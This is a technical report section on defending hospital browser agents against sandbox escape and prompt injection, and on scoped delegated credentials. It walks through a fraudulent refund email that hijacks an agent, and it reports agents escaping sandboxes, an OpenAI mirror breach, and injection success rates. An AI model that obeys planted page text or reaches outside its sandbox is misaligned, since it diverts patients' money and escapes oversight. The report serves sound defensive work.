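Perplexity released the code for SPACE in October 2026 (Albergotti, 2026, *Perplexity to give away its AI security software*) after testing it with nine frontier models. According to Goodtech's *Agents IA en roue libre*, none of the models' 118 attempts reached the host. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 3/118, or 2.5%. Attempts by the same model are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

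The network limits did much worse. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Isolating, Automating, Observing, and Evaluating Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that four of the models got past them in 11 of 54 runs, or about 20%. Perplexity then made its gateway decrypt connections, compare both site names with the allowlist and tie them to the destination address, as in step 4. The briefing gives no results for a repeat test.

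The vendor ran this evaluation itself, but a vendor has little reason to invent a 20% failure rate. The result suggests that a hospital choosing a hosted browser should ask about the gateway as carefully as it asks about the virtual machine.

### Tracekit Box

Ghosh's Tracekit Box, an October 2026 open-source system for coding agents, combines a micro virtual machine with strict egress control. Each job runs in a Firecracker machine that has no network card and can communicate only through vsock, a direct channel to its host. One vsock port carries commands in, another carries outbound connections, and a third delivers the start-up settings once and then closes. A separate program, the signer, is the policy decision point. It approves or refuses each command from the host, each connection and each changed file, and signs a record of the decision.

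The system files are read-only. Anything the agent writes outside its workspace stays in memory and disappears with the machine. The workspace is a copy of the user's project without its credential files. A proxy on the host adds real credentials to outgoing requests, so the machine never holds them. When the job ends, the agent's changes leave the machine as a patch, a file listing each edit. The signer has to allow every changed file before the host writes any of them to the user's project.

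When the agent requests a site on the allowlist, the proxy looks up the name, rejects forbidden addresses and gets a decision from the signer. It then connects to the address it checked and confirms that the name at the start of the encrypted connection matches the one requested. If the site is not on the list, the signer and then a person on the host must approve the connection before the proxy looks up the name. The proxy refuses if nobody answers within two minutes, and the agent cannot approve its own request.

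Box fails closed, so a fault blocks activity instead of letting it through unchecked. Box does not start without a signer unless the operator explicitly chooses to run it unrecorded. If the signer stops responding, every later request fails. The machine stops if Box cannot store a record it must keep, and outbound connections close as soon as any stop begins. An instruction from the signer to pause or kill the machine can take about 15 seconds to arrive, because Box checks for these instructions only at intervals.

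Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks on real virtual machines on 26 October 2026, and all passed in 28.5 seconds, including the image download and boot. In these checks, the machine had no external network interface. The proxy refused the cloud metadata address in 0.08 seconds and held a request to an unlisted site until it failed. A software package from a permitted source installed normally. In a separate demonstration, the signer made 46 decisions, seven on commands and 39 on connections.

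Ghosh also wrote 340 unit tests and 15 fuzz tests, which feed unusual or malformed input to a program. Fuzzing found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh fixed them all. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the record listed the right one. The proxy now rejects the kind of request that triggered it.

These are good tests of the mechanisms, but each end-to-end check covers one scripted case. Nobody has yet put a capable agent in Box and told it to escape, which is how Perplexity found the gap in SPACE. Ghosh did not benchmark Box's speed. The first version of Box lacks Firecracker's jailer, an extra layer that confines the Firecracker program on the host.

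Box would need changes before it could hold the refund agent's browser. Its ports include no dedicated channel for a live view or for CDP commands from outside, and its proxy refuses connections that hide the site's name, as those from Chromium-based software may. By default, the proxy decrypts only connections to sites that receive a stored credential. A stricter setting decrypts traffic to every permitted site, which is closer to SPACE's repaired gateway.

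### When a permitted service becomes the way out

An allowlist controls which services an agent can send data to directly, but some of those services pass data on. Ghosh gives the example of a download service that fetches software from other hosts on request. An agent can use it to send data to hosts that are not on the list, and the only remedy Ghosh offers is a shorter list. The refund agent's mailbox creates a simpler version of the problem because it can send email to anyone. Unless the hospital makes the account read-only or restricts its recipients, a misled agent could email a patient's ledger to an attacker without contacting a host outside the allowlist.

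A permitted service caused a serious incident at OpenAI. The company gave sandboxed agents access to an internal package mirror, a server that supplies software so that agents do not have to contact public sites. According to OpenAI's technical report, this mirror became the agents' main route to the internet in July 2026. OpenAI found on 5 July that the mirror had been compromised. Over two days it removed a shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the requests that agents could make. From 8 July, agents got out through a different flaw in the mirror. The first repairs had fixed known flaws but left a complicated program connected to both the agents and the internet.

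OpenAI later took the more drastic step of cutting off frontier models' internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, describes offline environments for training and evaluation, whose boundaries the company tested with its strongest models. A hospital cannot copy this fully because its agent has to reach a live billing console, but it can remove every service that the refunds do not require.

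Instructions to the model can make it less likely to cross the boundary. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases when something outside would help with a routine task. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox's rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, cut this by up to 96%. These measures depend on the model following the rules, so the network limits still have to work when it does not.

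The billing console has to be on the allowlist, and the boundary does not check what the agent does in the console. Ghosh says that Box controls which hosts an agent may contact but not what it sends them, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorised remote services from Airlock's guarantees. To stop the agent from writing off the wrong patient's debt, a control would need information about which patient's account the agent was supposed to change.

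## Hostile page content that reaches the agent through isolation

The refund agent has to read whatever patients send to the mailbox, so the network rules let those messages in. Isolation protects the computers around the browser from code in a message, but it doesn't stop text in the message from causing the model to send money somewhere else.

### How a fraudulent email reaches the refund agent

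Suppose a fraudster sends the email about a new card processor and asks for a refund to a different account. The email contains ordinary text and no code.

1. The webmail site removes any scripts from the message before displaying it. There are none, so the text arrives unchanged.
2. The remote browser draws the message. If it had contained a browser exploit, the disposable machine would probably have confined the damage.
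3. The isolation service passes the message on as pixels, drawing commands or cleaned HTML. The wording survives in all three.
4. The agent's software sends its capture of the page to the model, which receives the clerk's task and the fraudster's request together.
5. If the model accepts the explanation, it opens the billing console and enters the new account. The egress rules allow this because the console is a permitted site. Unless something else checks the refund itself, it goes through.
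6. The session ends and the service deletes the machine, but the money has already left.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) compares hostile page content to cross-site scripting, an older attack that plants a script in a page people trust. Websites defend against cross-site scripting by stripping executable markup from what users submit, which lets plain text through. That is safe in an ordinary browser because text cannot send a network request, but an agent that reads the text can send one with its user's authority.

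### Judging the words or their source

One defence is a detector that checks each page for planted instructions. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 16 models as detectors on 38,675 pairs of pages that differed only in whether an injection was present. Even frontier models raised many false alarms. A smaller specialised detector was faster, cheaper and more accurate overall. In the billing office, a false alarm would send a genuine patient's email to a clerk, which is tolerable if rare. Missed attacks are harder to limit because attackers can adapt. The same project includes a tool that uses feedback from the target agent to rewrite an injection after each failure.

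Other defences rely less on the wording of content and more on where it came from. Chrome limits the agent by website. Researchers have also built finer controls for regions of a page or single elements.

### Chrome's layered design

Google's browser agent, auto browse, runs inside the user's own Chrome, where the user may already be logged in to many sites. Parker set out its security design in December 2025. A Gemini model, the planner, reads pages and proposes actions. Google trains the planner on known attacks and uses prompting techniques that favour the user's instructions over page text, but it designed the agent on the assumption that a page may still fool the planner.

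**Origin sets** limit which websites a fooled planner can reach. For each session, Chrome's design keeps a read-only set of origins, whose content the agent may see, and a read-writable set, where it may also click and type. A hijacked agent could take data only from sites in the two sets and pass it only to sites in the writable one. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted origin, such as an advertisement, the browser does not pass that frame to the model. This design addresses the cross-site leaks that Darinor describes, in which text on one site made agents read another.

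**The gating function** controls those sets. When the planner tries to visit a new origin, the function checks whether the task needs it. The function never sees untrusted web content, so a hostile page cannot use its content to get its origin added. The same kind of check applies when a page navigates by itself. Chrome also separates the agent's other tool calls into reads and writes.

**A check on generated addresses** deals with a narrower leak, in which a misled model could expose a patient's name by opening a web address that contains it. Chrome uses a fixed rule to limit model-generated addresses to known, public ones.

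**The User Alignment Critic** is a separate Gemini model that reviews each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, so page text cannot mislead it directly. If it rejects an action, it sends the planner the reason, and repeated failures can return control to the user. The restricted input also limits what the critic can check. In the refund case, clicking "Issue refund" in the billing console matches the clerk's task. Unless the metadata includes the card used for the original payment, the critic probably cannot detect that the refund is going to the wrong destination.

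**User confirmations** come at three points. Chrome asks before the agent enters a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services. It also asks before Google Password Manager signs in, and the model isn't shown the password. Before a payment, message or other consequential action, the agent tries to pause for approval or hand the step to the user. The site list is a fixed check, but recognising a consequential action can depend on a model's judgement.

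A detector also scans every page for injections while the planner works, and can block actions based on flagged content. Google tests these layers with automatically generated malicious sites and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaches. Parker gives no attack success rates.

The first version tracked only the read-writable set, so the agent could presumably also click and type on sites it only needed to read. A separate read-only set could matter for a refund agent, because the agent could not send a patient's ledger to anyone from a mailbox in that set.

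Google launched auto browse on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026) and later opened it to eligible business users in the United States. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) lists the critic and limits on origins among the protections in place in August. Chrome also shows a work log in the tab and marks the agent's page visits in the browsing history. By October, subscribers in India could use auto browse on desktop and Android (Kanchwala, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*).

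According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent currently requests approval before it submits web forms, modifies data or opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Users may have to finish payments themselves. Google warns that these safeguards do not guarantee protection and calls monitoring the most important precaution. Neither Berschadski nor the help page mentions a separate read-only set, so it is unclear whether Google has shipped it.

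These confirmations would stop many bad refunds if clerks read them, but a clerk who has to approve every form saves less time. Origin limits also miss content, such as a button or a note, that another company's script writes into a page, because the browser treats it as the site's own. Iqbal found that on 1,270 live pages, browsers misattributed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed.

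### Masking content the site cannot vouch for

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls all the text and images in the untrusted parts of a page, and the output of any model that reads them. It also assumes that the website's owner is honest and labels those parts. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 labelling rules per site for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit.

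A script replaces each labelled region with a placeholder before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs information from a region, it asks a separate quarantined model, which reads the hidden text. The agent must specify the form of the answer in advance: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one of up to ten options. The software passes on the answer only if it has that form.

With the mailbox set up this way, the refund agent could ask whether a message requests a refund and for how much. It would get back only a yes or no and a number from 0 to 500, so the story about a new card processor could not reach it.

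The guarantee covers control flow, so hostile text cannot add an instruction to the agent's plan, but it can still corrupt data flow, the values the agent uses while following that plan. A quarantined model misled by hostile text can return the wrong amount or falsely confirm that a row is the one the agent wants. In a GitLab example, a false "yes" makes the agent give someone access to the wrong project. The model could return a wrong account number as easily as a wrong amount, so the refund agent should take the destination from the payment record, never from the quarantined model.

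Nikolić and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 ordinary tasks across ten purpose-built sites. The agents succeeded about as often with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Around 15% of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the agent saw less clutter. Agents declared four of 41 GitLab tasks unsolvable because these required free text, such as a contributor's name, but could complete them once a user had approved the text.

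The security test used strengthened versions of twelve attacks from an existing benchmark, planted in GitLab issues. The attackers' goals included deleting a project and adding their own login key. Against Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. The rate was 6% when one region had the wrong label, so a single labelling error was enough to break the guarantee. The margins of error on the non-zero figures are too wide to rank them confidently.

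If the owner supplies no labels, a language model can infer them from the page's structure with all the text removed. It missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, 5.8% of them on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. A hospital would do better to have the billing console's developer write the labels.

### Prismata: limiting both reading and clicking

Many websites will never supply labels. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that derives its own labels and disables buttons the task does not need. The assumed attacker can plant text in user posts, marketplace listings or advertisements on an honest site, and can adapt after failed attempts. The threat model excludes images, as well as attacks that need only the permissions the task already requires.

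A button's purpose is usually clear from the chain of elements between the top of the DOM and the button. Villa and colleagues call this chain the critical path. For each button, link or field, Prismata shows a model only the critical path and the user's task, and the model decides whether the task needs that control. A hostile review elsewhere on the page cannot influence the decision.

But sometimes the path itself contains untrusted text. Prismata therefore also reads the path one layer at a time, looking for signs such as a "Reviews" heading. It fixes each layer's trust level before looking at the next, and nothing inside an untrusted region can regain trust. Villa and colleagues borrowed this rule from Biba's 1977 work on data integrity. The permission for element *e* is the lower of the two results:

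cap(*e*, task) = min(cap_gate(*e*, task), cap_Biba(*e*, task)).

Ordinary code then removes content that the task does not need, makes some of the rest read-only and rejects clicks that exceed the permission.

The security argument covers how Prismata assigns permissions. If hostile text lies off the critical path or comes after a recognisable warning sign, at least one of the two decisions is free of it. The model can still misjudge a harmless path. Across 5,664 pages, Villa and colleagues found 90,408 paths to untrusted content. In 94 cases, or 0.10%, the content lay on the way to a working control with no warning sign before it. Language models did the annotation, so the 0.10% figure is an estimate.

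Villa and colleagues tested the Prismata defence with an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini on WebArena, a benchmark with realistic shopping, forum and code-hosting sites. The attacks were three kinds of deceptive pop-up designed to get the agent to click. On average, Prismata cut attack success from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised task success under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without attacks, it lowered task success from 29.9% to 26.6%, a relative drop of about a tenth.

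On 20 matched tasks, model costs rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even with heavy reuse of earlier results. Total model request time rose from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds, but many of the extra requests run at the same time, so the added wait may be shorter.

Pop-ups are a fairly easy case for this design because the task never needs them and Prismata can remove them. The refund agent has to read patients' messages, so Prismata would have to leave that text in place.

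### INTACT: one element at a time

As a page loads, Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element and what that element can do, such as receive a click or submit a form. A model then evaluates each element separately. Its input includes the user's task, that element's markup and a list of the operations chosen so far, but no text from other elements.

Ordinary code restricts each step the model proposes to the page element it is processing. If a note contains an instruction to click a button elsewhere on the page, the model can act only on the note, which has nothing to click. When the model later processes the button, the note is no longer in its input. The user must also consent to any step on third-party content.

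Iqbal assumes an honest website and an attacker who controls some third-party content on a single page. The agent's model may be fooled by any text it reads. Under those assumptions, INTACT keeps one page element's text out of decisions about other elements, limits each step to what its element can do, and requires consent for third-party steps. It does not guarantee that the agent will complete the task, because a decoy can lead the model to the wrong part of the page.

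To test this, Iqbal instructed a model to obey injected instructions and planted attacks on copies of 1,091 real webpages. A conventional planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through the planner, and none could go further than a request for consent. Some attacks asked the agent to copy page data into a field the attacker controlled. The conventional planner did so in 345 of 546 cases, and INTACT did so in none.

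However, users still have to pay attention to the consent requests. When a third party's script put a deceptive field and button directly into the page, more than 40% of attacks led to a consent request. INTACT would have made no requests on 979 of 1,091 harmless versions of the tasks, so requests may be rare enough for people to read them.

How much INTACT reduces task success is less certain because nobody executed the plans. Instead, a language model judged whether the selected elements could support each task. It approved 56.2% of INTACT's plans and 59.3% of the conventional ones, and on 3.7% of tasks it found only the conventional plan suitable. It rejected 10.0% of INTACT's plans and 4.9% of the conventional ones. INTACT cost about twice as much as the conventional planner and took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds. Iqbal estimates that running the model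 calls in parallel could reduce INTACT's time to 12.5 seconds.

For refunds, the larger problem is that INTACT's planner cannot compare values in different elements. To find a double payment, the agent has to compare two rows and then match them to a patient's request.

### A patient's message inside the billing console

Hostile text can also come from outside the mailbox. A patient portal might pass messages to the billing console, which displays them beside the payment record. The messages then have the same origin as the refund button, and the network gateway can identify them only as traffic from a permitted site.

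Reco, a security vendor, found a similar weakness in a Salesforce agent that ran on Claude Fable 5. A note planted in a sales record contained an instruction to look up another company's deals, and the agent ran the query even though it had been told to treat record text as data and to flag any commands there. A strong model with a clear warning can therefore still follow text in a trusted application, but one success does not establish a rate, and Reco has a commercial interest in such findings.

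The table applies each defence to a hostile patient message in the console. Nobody has tested them on this exact case.

| Defence | Treatment of the message | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's origin limits | Let it through, because the console is a listed origin | The agent follows it, unless the detector, critic or user intervenes |
| Content masking | Hides it, if the label is correct | The quarantined model returns a false amount or confirmation |
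| Prismata | Makes it read-only and disables unrelated buttons | The message misuses the refund button, which the task needs |
| INTACT | Trusts it as the site's own content, but keeps its text out of decisions on other elements | The agent clicks a link in the message without asking for consent |

Masking looks the most promising here. The experiments that support it are also the closest to this case, since the GitLab attacks came from text inside the application the agent was using. But limiting what the agent reads can't show whether a patient's claim is true. Checking the claim requires comparing the proposed refund with the payment record, which a request-level policy such as *CELLMATE*'s might do if it had the right data.

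### How often leading models still follow planted instructions

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on attacks against browser agents. In August 2025, as Willison (2025) recounts, 23.6% of 123 test attacks succeeded against its browser agent when it acted autonomously without mitigations. For the later Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported rates of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with added safeguards, against an attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. VentureBeat's coverage of the Opus 4.8 system card, published in May 2026, gave a rate of 31% before safeguards.

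The apparent rise may come partly from different ways of counting. The Opus 4.5 figures are the share of individual attacks that succeeded, while other tests count a scenario as lost if any attempt succeeds. Without safeguards, 13.8% of individual attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. On a test that counted scenarios, it lost 49.36% of them, according to *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, lost 1.29%.

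Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. In tests of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, reported in another VentureBeat article, a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, nearly every attack would have succeeded within 25 tries. Some scenarios were therefore much harder to attack than others, and an average rate can hide a few easy ones.

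The newer Opus 5 did much better. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains in agentic safety were in resistance to prompt injection, including in browsers. The Decoder reported that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but those tests used Anthropic's own software, so the model might do worse in another company's agent. Even on similar scenarios, if attacks truly succeeded 2.3% of the time, a test of this size would show no successes about one time in twenty. On Gray Swan's broader test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

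Comparable browser figures for other developers are scarce. VentureBeat compared safety documents for the models current in May and found that OpenAI had tested GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, while Google had published no injection results for Gemini 3. *It's a TRAP!* independently tested six models and found that injections succeeded in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1, but those models are now old. A hospital choosing an agent should ask for test results from the complete product it will use, with repeated attack attempts and hostile text placed where patients can write.

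## Agent identity, delegated authority and credentials

When a planted instruction gets past the model's defences, the harm depends on the agent's permissions. An agent allowed to process only a single refund can do much less harm than one that can do everything a clerk's login allows. To enforce that limit, the access gateway first has to tell the agent's requests apart from the clerk's.

### What the gateway has to establish

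The gateway must identify which agent sent a request, which organisation runs that agent, which person the agent is working for, and what task that person gave it. A session cookie identifies only an account, so it cannot provide any of this information when the agent and that person share an account.

The evidence should come from outside the model. The hosting system can identify the software it started, and the hospital's identity service can confirm that the software belongs to the hospital. The clerk's sign-in identifies the clerk. The system where the clerk started the task can supply the refund request number and the applicable limits. If the gateway relied on the model's description of its task, a fraudulent email could change that description along with the agent's behaviour. The hospital should therefore fix the limits before the agent opens the mailbox.

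*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also calls for proof of an agent's components. For sensitive work, it recommends a signed manifest listing the code's hash (a short fingerprint of the file), version and signer, and a check at run time that the loaded code matches. Enterprises can extend the manifest to the model, which would catch someone who swaps in a different model and keeps the agent's credentials. A hospital that rents its model over the internet can check its own agent software this way, but would probably have to rely on the provider's word about which model responded.

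None of this shows that the agent is behaving properly. An agent that believes a fraudulent email still has genuine credentials.

### The clerk's login, a separate account or delegated authority

The quickest arrangement is to give the agent the clerk's login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says this pattern is increasingly common and destroys accountability. The billing console would list every refund as the clerk's, so if money went to the wrong card, its log could not show whether the clerk or the agent had sent it. NIST has the same objection to agents that run on an employee's own computer under the employee's local account, which also makes it harder for the organisation to keep a central register of its agents.

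Giving the agent its own account separates its actions from the clerk's in the log, and the account can have a more limited role than the clerk's. This suits unattended work, such as an overnight search for duplicate payments. But the account does not identify the clerk behind each task, and it can let clerks do things they are not authorized to do. For example, a trainee who may view customer accounts but not issue refunds could bypass that restriction by instructing an agent whose account can issue them. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the instruction coming from a colleague instead of a hostile page.

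With delegated authority, the credential identifies both the clerk and the agent. The gateway can then allow only what falls within the rights of both and within the limits of the task:

*allowed* = *R*(clerk) ∩ *R*(agent) ∩ *R*(task).

A trainee's agent could not issue refunds because the trainee can't, and a senior clerk's agent could not write off debts because the agent itself lacks that right. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers delegation for anything beyond simple, tool-like operations.

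| Arrangement | Who appears in the log | What the agent can do | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's login | The clerk | Everything the clerk can | End the clerk's sessions and change the password |
| Own account | The agent | Whatever the account's role allows | Disable the account |
| Delegated authority | Both | Only what the clerk's rights, the agent's rights and the task all allow | Withdraw the delegation |

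The last row assumes that the application or the gateway understands delegation. Many billing consoles don't.

### Token exchange for one refund

OAuth is the usual standard for giving software limited access to an application. An authorisation server issues a token, which the software presents with each request. The token is often a JSON Web Token, a compact set of claims that the issuer can sign, encrypt or both (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026, *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*).

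An OAuth extension called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets the server combine two identities in one token. For the refund agent it would work like this:

1. The clerk signs in to the hospital's identity service and starts the task. The hosting software receives a token that identifies the clerk. This is the *subject token*.
2. The agent's software proves its own identity and obtains an *actor token*.
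3. The software sends both to the authorisation server and requests a new token for the billing console, with permission to read accounts and create refunds.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this clerk may delegate this work to this agent. The clerk's token can include a claim, `may_act`, that identifies a permitted actor. The server can also grant less than the software requested.
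5. The server returns a new, short-lived token.
6. A proxy outside the browser's machine adds the token to each request for the billing console. The gateway verifies the signature and uses the contents in its decision.

The software does not need to give the model any of these tokens. If the software leaves out the actor token at step 3, the server may return a token that identifies only the clerk. The standard calls this impersonation, and it brings back most of the problems of a shared login.

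The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "hospital-identity-service",
  "sub": "clerk-417",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent-7" },
  "aud": "billing-console",
  "scope": "account:read refund:create",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
    "request": "R-2093",
    "max_amount_usd": 500,
    "destination": "original-card"
  }],
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119500
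}
```

- **Issuer** (`iss`) is the service that signed the token. The gateway accepts only issuers on its own list, which is how it connects the agent to the hospital.
- **Subject** (`sub`) is the clerk whose authority the agent is using.
- **Actor** (`act`) is the agent. The number could identify one running copy, so that the hospital can stop that copy and leave the others working.
- **Audience** (`aud`) is the application that should accept the token. If the token leaks to the mail provider, the mailbox should reject it.
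- **Scope** (`scope`) lists broad permissions. Here the agent may read accounts and create refunds, but may not export ledgers.
- **Authorisation details** describe the task. A scope such as `refund:create` has no place for a $500 limit, so another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, adds structured fields whose meaning the application defines.
- **Issue time** (`iat`) and **expiry** (`exp`) count seconds from the start of 1970. This token is valid for five minutes from 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026.

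The gateway has to check every token field it relies on. It should not open the billing console for a token issued for a different application, even if the signature is valid. The fields about the refund have no effect until the policy decision point compares them with the actual request.

A five-minute token may expire before some slower agents finish a task. The hosting software can renew the token in the background, and the server can refuse the renewal if the clerk has cancelled the task. If the agent needs wider permission, the software should ask the clerk, though not often. NIST compares frequent requests to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until a tired user approves one.

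Anyone who obtains a signed but unencrypted token can read it, so a staff number is a better subject identifier than the clerk's name or email address. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. For a hospital, the answer depends on where the token goes, because the hospital's own gateway needs to identify the clerk but an outside website rarely does.

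### Proving which software is running

Step 2 of the exchange requires the agent's software to prove its identity. If it used a stored password, anyone who copied the password could pose as the agent. With workload identity, the infrastructure instead identifies a running program, or workload, from facts about how it started.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open specification for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. An administrator first writes a rule that assigns an identity to software with certain properties. For example, the rule might identify software from a particular container image, running under a particular system account on the hospital's servers, as the refund agent. When the program starts, it contacts a SPIRE component on the same host, which inspects the program through the operating system and checks its properties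 against the rule. If they match, SPIRE issues a certificate or token containing the agent's SPIFFE ID, which combines the hospital's domain with a path for the agent. The credential expires quickly and SPIRE replaces it automatically, so nobody has to store a permanent secret.

An intruder who controls the program can obtain its workload identity, because that identity depends on how the program started, which the intrusion does not change. The agent's software should therefore run on a different machine from the browser, so that a hostile page that takes over the browser has no workload identity to use.

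### Tokens tied to a key

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. NIST warns that such tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. A sender-constrained token works only alongside a private key. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is one way to do this:

1. The software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
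3. For each request, the software signs a short proof that contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The gateway checks that the key behind the proof matches the fingerprint, and that the proof is recent and fits this request.

A thief who copies the token from a log cannot produce the proof. But DPoP does not sign the request body, so it does not prevent changes to the refund's amount or destination in transit. It also does not stop an intruder who can use the key where it is stored. For a browser agent, the proxy that adds the token should also hold the key and sign the proof, which keeps the token and the key away from web pages.

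Another method ties the token to the client certificate used in the encrypted connection. It is less convenient here because the original connection ends at the egress gateway, which decrypts the traffic and then has to pass on the certificate's details or use a certificate of its own.

### Signed requests to outside websites

Token exchange needs an authorisation server that the application trusts. A public website has no such arrangement with the hospital, and may not be able to tell the agent from a person. HTTP Message Signatures, another IETF standard, let a sender sign chosen parts of a web request, such as the method, the address and a hash of the body. In Web Bot Auth, a scheme built on this standard for automated visitors, the operator publishes its public keys on its own domain, the agent's software signs each request, and the website fetches the key to check the signature.

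The signature shows who operates the agent, or at least who holds the key. If a hosted browser service signs the requests, the signature may identify the service but not the hospital. It also doesn't show that any clerk authorised the visit. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends cautious defaults, such as read-only access, for unfamiliar agents even when their credentials are valid. Inside the hospital, signed requests would mainly help the gateway detect changes made to a refund after it left the proxy.

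The standards are at different stages:

| Mechanism | What it adds | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | One token for the clerk and the agent | IETF standard since 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Detailed limits, such as a maximum refund | IETF standard since 2023 |
| SPIFFE | Identity for running software | Established specification from outside the IETF |
| WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) | Workload identity across different systems | In development in an IETF working group |
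| DPoP | Proof that the sender holds a key | IETF standard since 2023 |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Signatures on parts of a web request | IETF standard since 2024 |
| Web Bot Auth | A way for websites to find an agent operator's keys | Taken up by an IETF working group in 2025 |

Flanagan reports that agent identity came up repeatedly at the IETF's November 2026 meeting, in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents, and that much of the discussion concerned old problems. The refund agent can already use the published standards in the table if the billing console, or something in front of it, will accept a token.

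### Where the browser loses the narrow token

Most of these standards were developed around APIs, where a program sends a token with each call. A browser session usually relies on a cookie instead. When someone signs in to the billing console, the hospital's identity service sends the console a signed statement of who the person is. The console looks up the matching account, creates a session with that account's role and gives the browser a cookie. After that, the console checks the cookie and no longer uses the statement.

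If the hosting software adds the five-minute refund token to every request as an extra header, an older console will ignore the header and accept the cookie, which may be valid all day and allow ledger exports. Only the gateway can enforce the token. It can block an export that the cookie would permit, and it can remove the token from allowed requests before forwarding them.

The protection disappears if the agent can reach the console by another route, so the hospital should configure the console to accept the agent's sessions only through the gateway. It should also give each task a fresh browser. Otherwise, a page left open from one refund could send requests under the next refund's token.

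The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, described a wider version of this mismatch in its response to NIST, in which people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. An old billing console is an extreme case because better tokens will not help until the console or its gateway can read them.

### Restricted accounts, roles and sessions

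An administrator can create a separate account for the refund agent without changing the console's code. If the console has configurable roles, that account's role might allow the agent to view payments and issue refunds of up to $500, but not to export data or edit payment cards. The console then enforces these limits itself, even if the gateway fails. But built-in roles are often coarse. A role that includes refunds may also include write-offs, or may have no limit on the refund amount.

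One account for all the hospital's agents would be a mistake. In a Coalition for Secure AI failure scenario similar to the refund case, an invoice agent with broad access to financial systems follows a planted instruction, changes supplier records and starts fraudulent payments, all under a shared technical account. If each agent had its own account and the hospital separately recorded which clerk started each task, it could at least trace such payments.

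A better solution requires work from the console's developer. The console could accept the delegated token at sign-in and create a session limited to that token's scope and expiry. The browser would still use a cookie, but the session behind it would have only the agent's narrow rights and would record both names. The developer would need to change the sign-in code and the permission checks, but not the pages. For a product that many hospitals use, this change is probably worth requesting.

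NIST's August post advises replacing long-lived credentials with short-lived, tightly scoped ones. The post is mainly about tokens and API keys, the fixed codes that programs use to call a service, but the advice also applies to cookies. A hospital can shorten the agent account's session and end it when the task finishes. If the console has one timeout for everybody, the gateway can refuse the agent's cookie after a few minutes while clerks keep working normally.

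### Keeping secrets away from the agent

Restricting an agent's session and account still leaves a cookie and a password worth stealing. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials, which are valid credentials that nobody manages, and use them to gain more access. The sandbox escapes that O'Rahilly and Kaviani measured make this plausible. Secrets are safest when they are kept off the agent's machine.

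Tracekit Box's proxy already does this for coding agents. For a billing console, a proxy would have to manage a cookie:

1. A sign-in service outside the browser's machine logs in to the agent's restricted account and receives the real cookie.
2. The proxy stores that cookie and gives the browser a random placeholder.
3. When the browser sends a request with the placeholder, the proxy checks that the destination is the billing console and replaces the placeholder with the real cookie.
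4. If the console issues a new cookie, the proxy keeps it and leaves the placeholder in the browser.
5. At the end of the task, the proxy signs out of the console and deletes the real cookie.

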